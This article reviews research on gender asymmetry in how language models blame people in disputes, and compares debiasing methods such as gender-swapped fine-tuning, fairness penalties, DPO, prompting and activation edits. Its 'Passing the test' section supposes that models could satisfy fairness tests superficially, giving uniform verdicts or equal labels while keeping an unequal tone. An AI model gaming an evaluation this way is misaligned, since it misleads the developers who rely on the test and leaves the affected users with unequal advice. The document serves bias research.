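This comparison is the most direct evidence so far that post-training adds to the asymmetry. But a base model has not learned to answer questions and may continue the narrator's story instead. If many of its continuations contain no judgment, its measured gap will look small whatever associations it has learned. The comparison also can't show whether the example answers or the human preferences used in post-training caused any increase.

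Reasoning at length before answering didn't reliably narrow the gap. The Thinking version had a wider gap than the Instruct version in disputes between partners and a narrower one in public disputes. Alibaba trained the two versions separately, so either difference could come from the training rather than the reasoning.

The Qwen3 results and Levy and colleagues' results could both be right. OpenAI had already taught text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, so the OpenAI comparison begins after some post-training, while the Qwen3 comparison begins before any. Early post-training might create an asymmetry that later safety work reduces. The tasks also differ. Levy and colleagues made models choose between two named spouses, and a model could learn to make that choice more evenly while still lecturing men more than women in open answers. The companies also used different training data, so what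 reduced the gap in OpenAI's models might not reduce it in Alibaba's.

### How ordinary training can widen a gap

An experiment at Meta suggests how post-training could unintentionally produce unequal answers. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 prompts whose conversations never mentioned a person. They then trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and learned to favour those that a reward model scored above the group's average.

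The prompts came in pairs that differed only in a person's gender or race. As training went on, the answers scored higher for quality but became less equal within pairs. According to three language models used as judges, the answers differed more in advice, tone and assumptions about the person's ability, and contained more unprompted remarks about gender or race.

Demir and colleagues traced part of the problem to the reward model. They took answers containing no gendered words and scored each one twice, as a reply to a prompt about a man and as a reply to the same prompt about a woman. The score was higher with the prompt about a man 74% of the time. That difference alone does not affect GRPO, which only compares answers to the same prompt.

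The harm came from the reward model giving extra points to answers tailored to the gender in the prompt, which taught the language model to write different answers for men and women. Scoring with the man's prompt instead of the woman's raised the scores of answers originally written for the man's prompt by 0.38 points, but raised those of answers written for the woman's prompt by only 0.09.

A reward model for relationship advice could work the same way, scoring gentle answers highly when a woman confesses and blunt ones highly when a man does, even though no rater ever compared the two. This is an inference, because the experiment used general and medical questions. A higher score for men's prompts also doesn't show whom a model would blame in a quarrel.

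### Training on gender-swapped copies

The simplest remedy is to write each dispute in all four gender versions, attach the same verdict to every version and fine-tune the model on the result. Each verdict would then appear equally often with each pairing of genders, so gender would not help the model predict the verdict. This works even if the people who supplied the verdicts were biased, although their bias could still make the model too harsh or too lenient overall.

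In *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) switched the gendered words in news articles and fine-tuned two small models, BERT and Llama-3.2-1B, on about 10,000 samples. They measured the effect on stereotyping with StereoSet, a benchmark that scores how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. Training on the swapped text brought BERT's score to about 50, which means no preference.

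News text with no gendered words also brought the score to 50, and then tended to push it past 50 towards the opposite stereotypes. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model forgetting what it had learned, not from the swap. Forgetting also made the model worse at recognising whether a sentence was positive or negative, and the decline grew as the researchers used more text. Training on the unswapped articles did about as much damage as training on the swapped ones. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model didn't prevent this damage.

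Both models are tiny by current standards, and a larger model might lose less. But any test on disputes would need a comparison model that received the same amount of training without the swap. Otherwise, a weaker link between gender and blame might only mean that the model got worse at judging disputes.

### Penalising different answers

Training on swapped copies rewards equal verdicts only indirectly. A developer can also penalise unequal ones. If p is the probability that the model blames the narrator in each version of a dispute, the quantity that training minimises becomes:

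L = L(task) + λ·[(p(MM) − p(FM))² + (p(MF) − p(FF))² + (p(MM) − p(MF))² + (p(FM) − p(FF))²]

L(task) measures how poorly the model does its ordinary job, and λ sets the weight given to equality. Each of the four squared terms compares two cases that differ in one person's gender. If a model blames a man for refusing to move with probability 0.3 when his partner is a woman and 0.2 when his partner is a man, that comparison adds 0.01λ to the loss.

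Open advice has no single probability of blame, so Demir and colleagues tried several substitutes. Response Matching penalises differences in the probabilities of the next word:

L = L(GRPO) + λ·(average over words of D(q, q′))

Here q and q′ are the model's probabilities for the next word under the two prompts, given the same answer so far, and D measures how far apart they are. The penalty worked well on fixed-choice tests but much less well on open answers. When asked about the role of a "male" or "female" change management executive, the model gave the man general duties and made the woman an "Inclusion Champion". The probabilities at each word were similar, but small insertions added up to quite different answers.

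Their most successful method compares the quality of answers instead of the wording. It takes the answers to the man's prompt, changes their gendered words to fit a woman, and scores them alongside the woman's own answers under her prompt. It then does the reverse under the man's prompt. With r for the reward, x and x′ for the two prompts, y and y′ for the answers to them, and τ for the change of gendered words, the penalty is:

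½·(mean r(x, y) − mean r(x, τ(y′)))² + ½·(mean r(x′, y′) − mean r(x′, τ(y)))²

If both people get equally good answers, each difference is zero. Scoring both sets under the same prompt prevents a general preference for one prompt from distorting the comparison. The model's open answers were more equal than those from any other method, and its reward on prompts that don't mention anyone's gender or race stayed close to the reward from ordinary training.

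All the methods slowed the growth of bias during reinforcement learning, but none brought it back to its starting level. When the training also included questions for which gender or race should matter, the gap in yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals ended up as large as it did with ordinary training. The model was also less accurate than the ordinarily trained one on questions where different treatment was correct.

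Disputes would raise a further difficulty because the rules that change gendered words swap all of them, including those for other people. An answer telling a man that "she needs a husband who listens" would become "he needs a wife who listens", which changes both partners' genders. Developers would need a more careful rewriting step to change only one person's gender.

### Preferring fair answers to unfair ones

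Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, without a separate reward model. Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025), in *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, used it to reduce bias, with this loss averaged over all pairs:

L = −log σ(β·log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

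Here x is the prompt, y_w is the fairer answer and y_l is the less fair one. π is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the same probability for a frozen copy of the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly departures from the original model affect the loss.

The loss falls as training raises the probability of the fair answer relative to that of the unfair one. At the start, the model being trained is identical to the original, and the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22 if training doubles the probability of the fair answer and halves that of the unfair one.

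The researchers applied this to rewriting biased Chinese sentences and scored the rewrites with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human's version on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.218 to 0.286, compared with 0.248 for ordinary fine-tuning on examples. DPO reached only 0.223 with preference pairs from an earlier debiasing project, so the gain depended heavily on the choice of pairs. BLEU doesn't measure bias directly, and the paper reports no check on the model's other abilities.

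For disputes, it would be hard to tell which answer is fair. "You were wrong to refuse" may be a reasonable reply to a man, and is unfair only if the model excuses a woman who did the same. Direct preference optimization (DPO) compares answers to one prompt at a time, so it doesn't measure that difference. A developer could instead take the model's answer to a version that says "partner" throughout and use it as the preferred answer for all four gendered versions. This would work only if the model judged the neutral version well and didn't assume a gender there.

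### Instructions and internal edits

Users and companies that can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. *Auto-Search and Refinement* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) shows how a fixed instruction can make answers worse. One existing method starts every prompt with a sentence that contradicts a stereotype, such as one about a man called Austin who became a dental hygienist. When the question was what a credit card is, the model's answer mentioned Austin, and its quality score fell from 4 to 2.

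Xu and colleagues instead trained a small model to write a suitable instruction for each question. These instructions at least halved the bias of four open models, all now old, on multiple-choice questions about gender stereotypes. The researchers also report that ordinary answers stayed as good. Some fixed instructions had increased bias on questions that contained enough information to answer, possibly because the instructions drew attention to gender.

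A comparable instruction for quarrels might tell the model to imagine the genders reversed before it decides. In the closest evidence, the asymmetry persisted when Sharma and colleagues assigned models a nationality. This is discouraging but indirect, because those instructions didn't ask for equal treatment. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* tests a remedy on quarrels, but for bias towards the user rather than gender bias.

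Editing a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent a text, is a more direct intervention. A researcher could record the activations for many pairs of disputes that differ only in the other party's gender, then average the differences to get a direction that represents the change in gender. If v is that direction scaled to length 1, replacing an activation h with h − (h·v)v removes it. If the verdict depends on gender only through that direction, the verdict should no longer change with gender.

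No published study appears to have tested whether training removes the asymmetry in how models assign blame in disputes. Demir and colleagues describe a related method by Irpan and colleagues (2025), who trained models to have the same activations on a prompt with a biasing detail as on one without it. That training targeted flattery and attempts to bypass safety rules. To apply the method to disputes, researchers would have to remove the other party's gender from the prompt without confusing it with the narrator's, and still leave enough information for the model to use the right pronouns and understand a dispute about pregnancy.

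### Why success on stereotypes doesn't carry over

A method that works on stereotypes may not work on blame. Bolzoni and Capraro asked ten models to imagine who had written phrases such as one about a favourite doll or action figure. GPT-5.5 went against the stereotype about equally often for feminine phrases (10%) and masculine ones (9%), yet it had one of the largest gaps between male and female victims in the nuclear dilemma.

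Post-training can also affect stereotyping and asymmetry in blame differently. Liu and colleagues found that instruction tuning slightly improved Llama-3.2-1B's StereoSet score, from 71.8 to 69.2. In the 4B Qwen3 models, the gap in full blame between partners more than tripled. The comparison is only suggestive because the models differ, but a developer who checked only for stereotypes could easily miss a growing asymmetry in blame.

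### Passing the test and failing in use

A training method could also pass a test of blame without making advice fairer. In public disputes, Qwen3-8B fully blamed 38.5% of men and 39.1% of women. But correction and lecturing took up 21% of its answers to men and 8% of those to women, and it used more punitive words with men. Training that equalised only the verdicts could leave this difference in tone unchanged.

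Another risk is that training corrects for one person's gender but not the other's. In GPT-5 mini, removing the effect of the narrator's gender would eliminate a net shift of 1.6 points but leave the 8.1-point shift from the counter-party's gender. Training only on mirrored couples, in which a man wrongs a woman or a woman wrongs a man, could leave both effects in place, because b1 and b2 only have to be equal, not zero, for the two versions to get the same result.

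Suppose training leaves a model with b1 = b2 = 0.4 and b3 = 0, and the model blames the narrator in 20% of disputes between men. It would blame 27% of men who wrong women and 27% of women who wrong men, so it would pass a test that compares only those two rates. But it would blame 36% of women who wrong women, and so would judge mothers and daughters, or two girlfriends, more harshly than fathers and sons, or two boyfriends.

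A model can most easily satisfy a penalty on differences by giving every case the same verdict, since the penalty is zero whether it excuses everyone or blames everyone. Three of the ten models in the nuclear dilemma already gave identical answers to every version. Excusing every narrator would treat men and women equally, but it would also reassure the roughly one in five narrators in Sharma and colleagues' set whom the forum had blamed.

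A model might also learn to say that both partners share the fault in every quarrel. That verdict would harm a woman whose husband controls her money, for example. A test with only two labels would score such a model as perfectly consistent, but the more detailed labels that van Nuenen and Sachdeva use would show the pattern.

Training could also overcorrect. Fernandes and colleagues warn that blunt attempts to correct the disparities they found could disadvantage other groups, and they recommend checking any fix on several measures. For disputes, those checks would cover people who appear in none of the four versions, such as non-binary narrators, and cases where gender might legitimately affect the advice. Demir and colleagues applied their penalties only to prompts where they judged gender or race irrelevant, and someone would have to decide whether gender is relevant to quarrels involving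 pregnancy or physical danger.

### An experiment that would settle it

The experiment needs an open model whose developer has released the base version and, ideally, the version after each stage of post-training. Researchers would first measure the asymmetry at every stage. Since a base model can't follow instructions reliably, they could compare the probabilities it gives to "at fault" and "not at fault" as endings to a fixed sentence. If the asymmetry were already present in the base model, post-training could not be its only source. If it appeared only after training on human preferences, the obvious next step would be to examine the reward model.

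They would then train separate copies of the post-trained model, one with swapped disputes, one with the penalty and one with DPO, and test an instruction and an internal edit on further copies. One control copy would receive no extra training. Another would train on the same number of disputes and verdicts with the original genders only, to show how much of any improvement came from forgetting or from practice at judging disputes. They would repeat each training run several times to measure how much the results vary by chance.

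Sharma and colleagues' 11,270 disputes are enough for both training and testing, if all four versions of each dispute are kept in the same set. If 10% of verdicts flip at random, about 3,800 test disputes would be needed to measure any remaining net shift to within one percentage point, because 1.96 × √(0.10/3,800) is about 0.01. That leaves more than 7,000 for training. The test should also include disputes from another source, and some in which names or words such as "my wife" reveal gender instead of tags like "29m", since a model could learn to ignore only the tags.

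The researchers should define success before training begins. A reasonable standard would require the net shifts for both the narrator and the counter-party to be within one point of zero, and scorers who can't see gendered words to find no meaningful gap in tone. The model should still blame narrators in clear cases and distinguish shared fault from sole fault. It should recognise abuse at least as well as before, according to expert labels, and do no worse on unrelated tasks.

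If the penalty met this standard and the control copies didn't, developers would have good reason to use the penalty. If it equalised the labels but not the tone, they would need to train on open answers as well. If the control copy trained on the original genders improved just as much, swapping genders would have added nothing. Outsiders can run this test only on open models, but the companies behind the most widely used chatbots could run it on their own models.
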